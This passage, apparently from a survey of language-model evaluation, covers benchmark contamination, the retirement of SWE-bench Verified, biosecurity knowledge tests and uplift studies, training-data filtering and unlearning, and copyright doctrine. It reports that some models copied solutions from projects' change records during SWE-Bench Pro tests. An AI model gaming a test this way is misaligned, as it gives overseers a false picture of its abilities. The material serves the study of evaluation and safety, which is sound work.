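A search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. None of the filters that developers use removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates on its own. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

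Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the main training text and the judge missed some real duplicates. The MBPP figure is less certain to be a lower bound. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated pairs, so a few false alarms are likely among the 100 or more candidates for each exercise. But checking only the closest match still found a duplicate for about 90% of the exercises, so duplicates of MBPP are clearly very common, as expected for the kind of exercises beginners everywhere practise on.

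The definition is also broad, since in 63% of the CodeForces pairs the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm. A model that has learned the algorithm still has to notice that it applies to the new problem, which is a large part of what a programming contest tests.

### Gains that stop at the benchmark

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" half), with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested it on the original questions from both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark.

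The first benchmark, MuSR, contains three kinds of reasoning problem, and the experiments used one, a set of 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program generates each mystery from a tree of facts, so the researchers could make duplicates by writing a new story around the same tree or by changing branches that don't affect the answer.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
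|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

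On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on exact copies or on semantic duplicates. It hardly changed on TrueDetective, a related benchmark of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves, but they also raised it by nearly 12 points on HumanEval, a related set of programming exercises, so the gains look like ordinary progress in programming.

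#### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%, so the test is far too hard to show whether the model has become slightly better at solving mysteries. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, which aren't closely related to logic puzzles.

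It is also unclear whether the model needed duplicates. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate training items closest to MuSR hardly changed the score, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as evidence that similarity alone isn't enough. But even those items didn't look much like MuSR mysteries, because nothing in Olmo 3's data did. The equal gains on both halves suggest that the model learned how MuSR mysteries work. Fine-tuning it on new mysteries from the same program, with no counterparts in the test, would show whether ordinary practice has the same effect.

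#### A realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to reproduce the amount of soft contamination that occurs naturally. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were semantic duplicates:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 training items

They therefore made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and mixed these 500 items into a fine-tuning set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models trained on a clean set. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during the second half of training.

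The dose of duplicates is realistic for MBPP, but the test used MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data searched. Mysteries of one kind also made up 5% of the fine-tuning set. The experiment shows that a fairly small number of duplicates can raise a score, but not how much soft contamination has raised any model's published scores.

### Neither recitation nor the intended ability

Shallow generalization doesn't fit a simple division between memorization and generalization. A model that solves an unseen MuSR mystery hasn't memorized it, so an extraction test would find nothing. By the usual definition the model has generalized, because the mystery was new. But MuSR is meant to measure reasoning over long stories, and the model may have learned only how MuSR's program builds a mystery.

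"New cases" can mean new questions from the same benchmark or new questions about the same subject from elsewhere, and a model can do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Whoever reports a score therefore needs to state the range of tasks it is supposed to apply to.

Parallel tests cannot rule out shallow generalization. Zhang and colleagues designed GSM1k to be as similar to GSM8K as possible, so a model that has practised on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K will do well on both. Similar scores on the two tests rule out only reliance on the particular questions in GSM8K. To detect shallow generalization, researchers need a test of the same skill in a different form. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting such a test as a control next to every benchmark score, and choosing one on which the model already scores well above chance.

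#### When practice is legitimate

Students also prepare for algebra exams by working through similar problems, which isn't usually considered cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a related objection, that developers could simply train models on every common kind of task. If the models then do those tasks well, it may not matter in practice how far their abilities extend beyond them. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this point but reply that developers who take this approach should say so, because people reading a test score usually assume that training and test data are separate.

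Whether practice is legitimate depends on the claim the score supports. If a company wants a model to write short Python functions, training it on thousands of them is sensible, and a high MBPP score is good evidence that the training worked. The HumanEval result suggests that such practice can also help on other exercises. But if the company cites a MuSR score as evidence that its model reasons well in general, practice on MuSR-style mysteries undermines the claim.

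Practice also makes comparisons between models less fair. If one developer has trained its model on many problems that resemble a benchmark and another hasn't, the difference between the models' scores partly reflects how much each one practised. Training on exact test questions is harder to defend, because the score then doesn't even show whether the model can answer other questions of the same kind.

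### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of how well models could do real programming work. It contains 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and must write a fix. It passes if its fix passes hidden tests, which come from the fix the project's own programmers made. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after experienced programmers removed faulty tasks from an earlier version.

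In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. Programmers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function to have a particular name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

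The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix from only the task's identification number.

The two problems make each other worse. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django project had added a parameter with that name around that time. A capable programmer without this knowledge could write a working fix and still fail the tests. GPT-5.2 could benefit without reciting the original fix, because the one detail it recalled was enough to reveal what the tests required.

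OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Its evidence shows that exposure occurred and could help, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the models gained from it or run a parallel test like the one Zhang and colleagues wrote for GSM8K. The faulty tests are reason enough to distrust small differences between high scores. The research organization Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

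OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement lasted less than five months. The best models' pass rate on the public part of the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

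By then the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings. The Decoder reports that the firm had found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks. These models could look up the answers during the test without having memorized them, so removing benchmark questions from the training data would not have prevented this.

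## Evaluating dangerous knowledge

When evaluators check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, they fail a model that can provide a working method, whether it recites the method from a paper, works it out from general science or finds it on the web. The person asking gets the same help in each case. Benchmark builders, by contrast, discount a high score if the model recalled the answers or looked them up.

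A wrong score also has different consequences. On an ordinary benchmark, the main worry is a score that is too high. If a dangerous-knowledge score is too high, the developer takes precautions it may not need, which is usually tolerable. A score that is too low is much worse, because the developer may release a model that can help with an attack.

### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

Because a public test of the most dangerous facts in biology would itself be dangerous, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests related knowledge instead. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, gives lower current numbers: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in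 chemistry.

Experts set out the stages an attacker would have to go through, then wrote questions about knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is close to it or is one part of it. A cyberweapon, for example, needs several components, so a question can cover one component without explaining how to build the weapon. Other experts flagged anything they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues removed it.

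A set of public questions can stand in for dangerous knowledge only if scores on it track that knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models did about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after a treatment meant to remove the dangerous knowledge. This is a good sign, but they tested only two models, and the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones.

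### What a score near chance shows

With four options, random guessing gives 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest:

expected score = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

On four-choice questions, a model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest should score 40%. Li and colleagues consider a low score good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. They don't take a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine separate facts into the series of steps a weapon requires.

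A model that scores 25% may still have some knowledge. If it knows the answers to ten of the 1,273 biology questions and guesses the rest, its expected score rises by only 0.6 points, and luck alone can easily move the score by two points. Those ten facts might all concern the same weapon. The weights may also hold knowledge that the model doesn't express, which is a particular worry after unlearning.

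Scores well above 25% are hard to interpret for a different reason. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, and that three models given the options without the questions scored 50% to 55%. A model could therefore score 46% while knowing nothing about the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they hid the options, calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer after the question, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, scored 72% on the full test, 65% on the first version and 46% on the second.

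### Practical troubleshooting

People doing laboratory work often need help with experiments that have failed for reasons not covered in textbooks. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, covers this kind of problem. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it is one of a set of tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the Center for AI Safety. A companion, the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, covers practical knowledge about the pathogens that most concern biosecurity experts.

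Guessing helps much less on the VCT than on WMDP. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must identify all the correct ones, so a random guess has at most a 1 in 16 chance of success. Human experts averaged only 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, and also that the best model in the original 2025 study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialties.

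By 2026, such scores were no longer limited to the largest companies' models. Code World Model, a model for programming, scored about as well as the experts on both tests, and other models with downloadable weights did as well or better. Code World Model's developers were not trying to teach it virology, so the ability probably came from general training.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first model with downloadable weights, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. This refusal rate measures how often the model withholds an answer, regardless of whether it could give one. The VCT measures that ability, so a model can score well on the VCT and also have a high refusal rate.

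### Measuring how much a model helps people

A model's own score doesn't show what someone could do with its help. Researchers call that benefit uplift, and measure it by comparing two groups of people:

uplift = average performance of people with the model − average performance of similar people without it

The formula resembles counterfactual memorization, but researchers leave out the model rather than a training text. Uplift depends on whether people could have managed without the model, not on how the model acquired its knowledge. The group without the model normally has the internet, so a model that recites a dangerous document perfectly may provide little uplift if anyone can find the same document with a search engine.

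#### Written and computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten had no scientific background and answered the written questions, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did one longer coding task each.

| Test | Novices with the internet | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
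|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall. This figure is an odds ratio; accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, novices with AI scored 25%, and experts scored 33%.

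AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than searching. If so, some of the uplift on the other tasks came from AI helping novices find the right information. But a missing instruction and some model refusals also affected this task, so the result is weak evidence.

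#### Laboratory work

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned about half to use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one.

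Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI may have helped people grow cells, since 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

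The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones, so the different results are probably due more to the tasks than to the models. Benchmark questions use experts' vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

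A high VCT score is therefore weak evidence that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. But neither study provides much evidence about people using the far more capable models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Filtering text before training

If a model gets its dangerous knowledge from a limited set of documents, a developer could leave those documents out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying which biology documents they removed from the training data. Privacy researchers make the same kind of comparison for a single record; here, each filtered model serves as a retrained reference model for a whole topic.

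The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked from the scientific papers behind WMDP's biology questions. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data.
2. A classifier trained to recognize the target topics judged the remaining documents and removed those it flagged.

The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the second-stage classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5.0%. Even using both stages throughout would have added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

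| Model | All biology questions | Without easily guessed questions | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, both filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. When they could see the options, they scored well above 25%, even after the most easily guessed questions were removed. The models may still have picked up clues from the wording of the options, or they may have known a little from general biology or from documents that the filter missed. The scores with the options hidden make the first explanation more likely.

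O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filter had merely removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 documents containing multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both models improved by about two points on the version of the biology test that excludes easily guessed questions, so the gap between them remained.

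#### Persistence under further training

People can train a downloadable model further, and earlier research found that a few hundred steps of further training could undo safeguards that developers added to a finished model. The effects of filtering lasted much longer. The filtered models still did much worse than the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the target topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not change their scores on those topics.

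A plausible explanation is that a finished model with safeguards still has the knowledge, so further training only has to bring it back out, while a filtered model has to learn it. Learning it takes more text and more training but is still possible, and O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms.

The models were also small and fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped increasing the amount of training once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on WMDP's biology questions, while other models of similar size score 61% to 72%. The researchers measured knowledge only with questions like these, so they didn't test whether filtering would reduce the help a person could get from a model in practice.

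#### Text in the prompt

Filtering affects what a model knows, but the model can still use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. When a filtered model had the relevant summary in its prompt, it answered well, as the unfiltered model did.

The questions were meant to be trivial even for non-experts who had the summary, so the test shows that the filtered models could find an answer in a passage, not that they could apply it to a new problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a document with a search tool, a person often can too, which limits the uplift. A model that can explain a difficult paper or adapt its method might still help a good deal.

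A memorization test with matched controls would not count an answer the model copied from the prompt. A hazard evaluator does count such an answer if users will have search tools, so the evaluator has to test the model with the tools that come with it.

### Working out what no document states

A model that can multiply could still work out 2^100 if the value were deleted from its training data. Similarly, a model might be able to work out some dangerous methods that appear in no training document, using principles scattered across thousands of harmless documents.

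Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make this argument about deletion in general. A developer can identify and delete a particular paper on designing viruses, but not a general pattern that a model has learned from many documents, such as how to make toxic molecules. They give three examples outside weapons research:

- A model may produce a phone number that is missing from its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.
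- An image generator trained without any official pictures of Mickey Mouse can still draw something like him, having seen the character in people's personal photographs.
- A model may infer someone's state of health from public facts in the prompt and from the records of similar people, even after a developer has removed that person's own records and retrained it.

The examples differ in relevance. A model that produces a phone number by chance has no information about whose it is. The image generator's developers had removed the images that raised the copyright problem, but its training data still included the character, so they had deleted too little for this purpose. The health example is the closest to working out a dangerous method, because the conclusion isn't written down anywhere. It is hypothetical, though it uses the same reasoning as the case of Mr. S, the smoker.

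Differential privacy permits such an inference, but a hazard evaluator can't accept a weapon design on the ground that no training document contained it.

The Deep Ignorance results offer some reassurance about small models. The models were trained on a lot of ordinary biology, yet they scored near chance with the options hidden, so they evidently did not reconstruct most of the missing answers. But WMDP mainly tests factual knowledge, and nobody can deduce an arbitrary experimental result from general principles. A much larger model might work out a procedure even if it could not have inferred the facts in the test.

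O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. By contrast, they say, filtering has not reliably prevented tendencies such as writing toxic text, which require no precise knowledge. General scientific reasoning is also hard to filter out, because a model can learn it from textbooks, worked problems and research papers on almost any subject.

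### Knowledge shared with ordinary science

Bogen and colleagues note that deleting too little leaves the pattern in place, while deleting too much removes knowledge that nobody meant to lose. The two problems overlap in biology, where a virologist developing a vaccine uses many of the same terms as someone studying how to make a virus more dangerous. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their list of terms on labelled documents, it caught 98% of those on the target topics, but about 42% of the documents it flagged were about something else.

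Filtering barely lowered the models' general scores, but those scores are little evidence of how well the models know the subjects closest to the filtered material. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their check on harmless biology because it overlaps so much with WMDP. A filtered model could therefore still know school biology but be much less useful to a virologist.

Removing knowledge from a finished model can cause similar losses. Li and colleagues' method largely preserved scores in college biology but greatly reduced them in introductory virology and computer security. They didn't try it on chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

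Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tested three methods of removing dangerous knowledge on two models, using the biology papers that WMDP's developers had collected for this purpose. College biology scores fell in all six cases, by 2 to 27 points. The same method could lower one model's score slightly and the other's a lot, so much of the damage seems to come from imprecise methods rather than from unavoidable overlap between dangerous and college biology.

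Better methods would still have to deal with facts useful for both defence and attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest that companies offer the public a model without this knowledge and give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a variation for companies that keep their weights private. A company could train a single filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users. This would rely on the model's ability to use text in its prompt, which is a weakness when anyone can download the model and supply the papers themselves.

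## Ideas, facts and expression in copyright law

A hazard evaluator cares about the method in a virology paper, however it is worded. Copyright law protects the particular way the paper is written, which belongs to the authors or their publisher, but lets any reader use the method and repeat the findings. Courts have spent well over a century working out how to separate a work's expression from its ideas and facts.

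### A bookkeeping system and a telephone directory

In 1859 Charles Selden published a book that explained a new bookkeeping system and included blank forms for using it. The system fitted a day's, a week's or a month's accounts onto one page or two facing pages. W. C. M. Baker later sold account books that worked in much the same way but arranged the columns and headings differently, and Selden's widow sued him.

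The US Supreme Court ruled for Baker in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system but not the system itself, for which he would have needed a patent. Since nobody could use the system without forms like his, the forms were free to use as well.

Congress later put the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that this section excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems, methods of operation, concepts, principles and discoveries from copyright, whatever form the author gives them.

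Copyright doesn't protect facts, for a related reason that the Supreme Court gave in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers. Feist, which published a larger regional directory, asked to use the listings. Rural refused, but Feist used them anyway. Feist's directory contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented to catch copiers.

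Feist won even though it had clearly copied Rural's telephone listings, because copyright protects only what is original. A work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Nobody creates the fact that a person has a certain telephone number, and the labor of collecting such facts doesn't make them original. A compiler can own an original selection or arrangement of facts, but Rural had listed all its customers in alphabetical order, which wasn't original.

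Rural's invented listings proved where the text came from, much as a long verbatim match does for an extraction researcher, but proof of origin was not enough to establish infringement. By the same reasoning, a model that learned the value of 2^100 from a textbook has taken nothing that the textbook's author owned.

### How much of a plot belongs to its author

Stories are harder than directories, because a story contains both ideas and expression at many levels of detail. Judge Learned Hand described the problem in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Anne Nichols had written a successful play, *Abie's Irish Rose*, and claimed that a film, *The Cohens and the Kellys*, copied it. Hand pointed out that one can describe any play more and more generally by leaving out more and more of what happens. This is now known as the abstractions test. Here is the plot of Nichols's play at four levels,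 from the most general to the most detailed:

1. Two young people marry against their families' wishes.
2. The children of a Jewish father and an Irish Catholic father marry in secret. The fathers are furious, but they make peace after the couple have children.
3. Both fathers disown the couple. At Christmas each turns up with presents for a grandchild he has never seen, one with gifts for a boy and the other with gifts for a girl, and they argue about which it is. The couple have had twins, and each twin has a grandparent's name.
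4. The whole script, with every scene and line of dialogue.

The first level is an idea that was old long before 1930, and nobody could own it. Copyright plainly protects the play at the fourth level. The film matched the second level fairly closely, with a feud between the fathers, a secret marriage, a grandchild and a reconciliation, but its plot depended on an inheritance instead of the twins. Hand held that the film did not infringe, even if the filmmakers had taken these elements from the play.

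A film that followed the third level closely would probably infringe even with entirely new dialogue, though that might depend on how much else it took. Hand said that copyright can't protect only the exact words, because a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. He offered no formula for finding the line between idea and expression, writing that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

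The same levels apply to a language model's output. If a user asks for a comedy about feuding fathers-in-law and the model writes one that matches the second level, the reasoning in Nichols permits it. If the model also includes the twins, the names and the mismatched presents, it may have copied protected expression, even in new words. A test that looks for 50 matching tokens would find nothing in either case.

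### Filtering a computer program

Computer programs made the problem worse, because a program is a text written to do something. *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) concerned a component that let a scheduling program run on different operating systems. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai used code from his old employer's component, and that code made up about 30% of Altai's first version. When Altai's managers found out, they had other programmers rewrite the component without it. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, and the appeal was about the rewritten one.

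The appeals court compared the programs in three steps:

1. **Abstraction**: describe the original program at several levels, from the individual lines of code up to its overall purpose. This is Hand's method applied to software.
2. **Filtration**: at each level, remove whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, material in the public domain, anything that efficiency requires, and anything that outside constraints require, such as the need to work with a particular operating system.
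3. **Comparison**: ask whether the defendant copied a substantial part of what is left, and how important that part is to the original program.

Altai won because very little remained after filtration. The rewritten version shared almost no code with the original, most of the similar parameter lists were in the public domain or followed from what the programs had to do, and the overall organization was too obvious to count for much.

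Courts rely heavily on two doctrines in the second step. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect expression when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. There are only a few short ways to write that Paris is the capital of France, so someone who owned all of them would in effect own the fact. The other doctrine denies protection to stock scenes, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. In a 1980 case about works on the Hindenburg airship disaster, the same appeals court held that a scene in a German beer hall was standard for the setting, so any author could use one.

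Haviv and colleagues add that the elements a court filters out can change over time. An element that was once expressive may lose protection when it becomes an industry standard or a genre convention, while a fictional character may gain protection as its author develops it.

Filtration somewhat resembles the methods researchers use to discount generic text, but it removes different things. A telephone number is hard to predict, so a measure in bits would count it as memorized if a model had stored it, but a court would filter it out as a fact. Conversely, a talented novelist's sentence may be fairly predictable to a good language model and still be original. Haviv and colleagues make a similar point about mathematical proofs that models must store information about their training data. The proofs don't establish whether that information is expression.

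### Substantial similarity and independent creation

To win an infringement case in the United States, the owner of a work has to prove that the defendant copied it and took enough of its protected expression. Direct proof of copying is rare, so owners usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are hard to explain without copying. Courts decide whether the defendant took enough by asking whether the two works are substantially similar, often from the point of view of an ordinary member of the work's audience.

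How similar a copy must be to infringe depends on the kind of work. Haviv and colleagues describe a range from thin to thick protection. A news article that mainly reports facts gets thin protection, so only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A novel with well-developed characters gets thick protection, so even a thoroughly reworded version can infringe if it reproduces the characters, their relationships and the structure of the story.

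Independent creation is a complete defence to copyright infringement. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court imagined two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original, and neither poet has infringed. Patent law is stricter, since an inventor can infringe a patent without having heard of it. Unconscious copying can still infringe copyright. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an earlier hit when he wrote "My Sweet Lord".

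A developer that trained a model on a novel would struggle to use this defence, because the training data is evidence that the model had access to the book. Leaving the book out might not be enough, because near-duplicates of its passages can remain in the data, as they did in the retraining experiments by Liu and colleagues. Copying from a copy still counts as copying, so a court could trace the words back to their author.

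### Eleven words, two seconds and a programming language

European Union courts draw a similar line. They treat a work as original if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and the Court of Justice has applied this standard to very short extracts.

*Infopaq* (2009) concerned a Danish company that monitored the press for its clients. It scanned newspaper articles, searched them for keywords, and printed each keyword with the five words on either side of it, eleven in all. The court held that printing such an extract could count as reproducing part of the article. Copyright does not protect single words, but an author can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them. The court left the Danish courts to decide whether the extracts were original.

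Eleven words is therefore not a minimum length, because a shorter phrase might be original. Many eleven-word extracts are not original. In one example from the case, the words around the keyword, the name of the telecommunications company TDC, reported the company's expected sale, which leaves little room for creativity.

*Pelham* (2019) arose when music producers took about two seconds of rhythm from a track by the German band Kraftwerk and repeated it throughout a new song. The court held that the producer of a recording can object to the use of even a very short sample of it, unless the new track changes the sample so much that a listener can't recognize it. This right doesn't depend on originality, so the case doesn't show that two seconds of rhythm is an original work.

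*SAS Institute* (2012) reached the opposite result. World Programming studied how SAS's statistical system behaved, without access to its source code, and wrote software that could run programs written for that system. The court held that the rules on software copyright don't protect a program's functions, its programming language or the format of its data files, so World Programming could build a program that did the same things. But the court said that reproducing parts of SAS's manual might infringe if those parts were original, much as Selden could own his explanation but not his system.

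#### Why extraction researchers ask for more words

Extraction researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as evidence that a model has memorized a text. The extracts in *Infopaq* were less than a third as long, but the Court of Justice was deciding whether copyright could protect them, so the difference in length doesn't make the researchers more lenient towards copying.

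In *Infopaq*, everyone knew where the eleven words came from because the company had scanned the articles. The court had to decide only whether such a short extract could be original. An extraction researcher, by contrast, has an output that matches a training text and wants to know whether the model took it from that text. A longer match helps to rule out coincidence, and the passage's originality doesn't matter to this question.

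At the same conversion rate, eleven words is about 15 tokens, not much more than the ten-token endings that ordinary prediction sometimes matched in the Wikipedia test. An eleven-word match between a model's output and a newspaper article might therefore be long enough for European copyright to protect, yet still be weak evidence that the model memorized the article. A 37-word match with Poe's "The Raven" is strong evidence of memorization, but the poem has long been in the public domain.

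### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It was the first copyright dispute over AI training to reach a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote in the opinion that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", about whether the copied material was original and whether copying it was fair.

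Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Anyone may copy opinions by US judges. ROSS, a start-up, was building a search engine that would answer a plain-language legal question with passages from a bank of about ten million opinions.

ROSS hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions. The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

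#### Showing that the questions came from the headnotes

In the federal trial court for the District of Delaware, the main dispute was whether the memo questions copied the headnotes or drew on the opinions themselves. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording was close to a memo question but quite different from the opinion. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared each headnote with the question and the opinion, and concluded that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The law firm FKKS reports that he also judged substantial similarity himself because, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

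This comparison is somewhat like a matched control. A question that resembled both the headnote and the opinion could have come from either. By keeping only questions that were much closer to the headnote, Bibas ruled out the opinion as the source. He left the other headnotes for trial.

#### Originality

The headnotes had to be accurate and concise, and Westlaw told its editors generally to follow the court's own language. ROSS therefore had a serious argument that the editors had little room for creativity. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), which outside parties filed in support of ROSS, argued that individual headnotes lack originality and that the merger doctrine rules out protection for them.

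The Third Circuit disagreed. In passages that TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes, Montgomery-Reeves reasoned that editors had to decide which point each headnote would cover and how much background it needed to make sense without the opinion. Those choices showed the "creative spark" that *Feist* requires.

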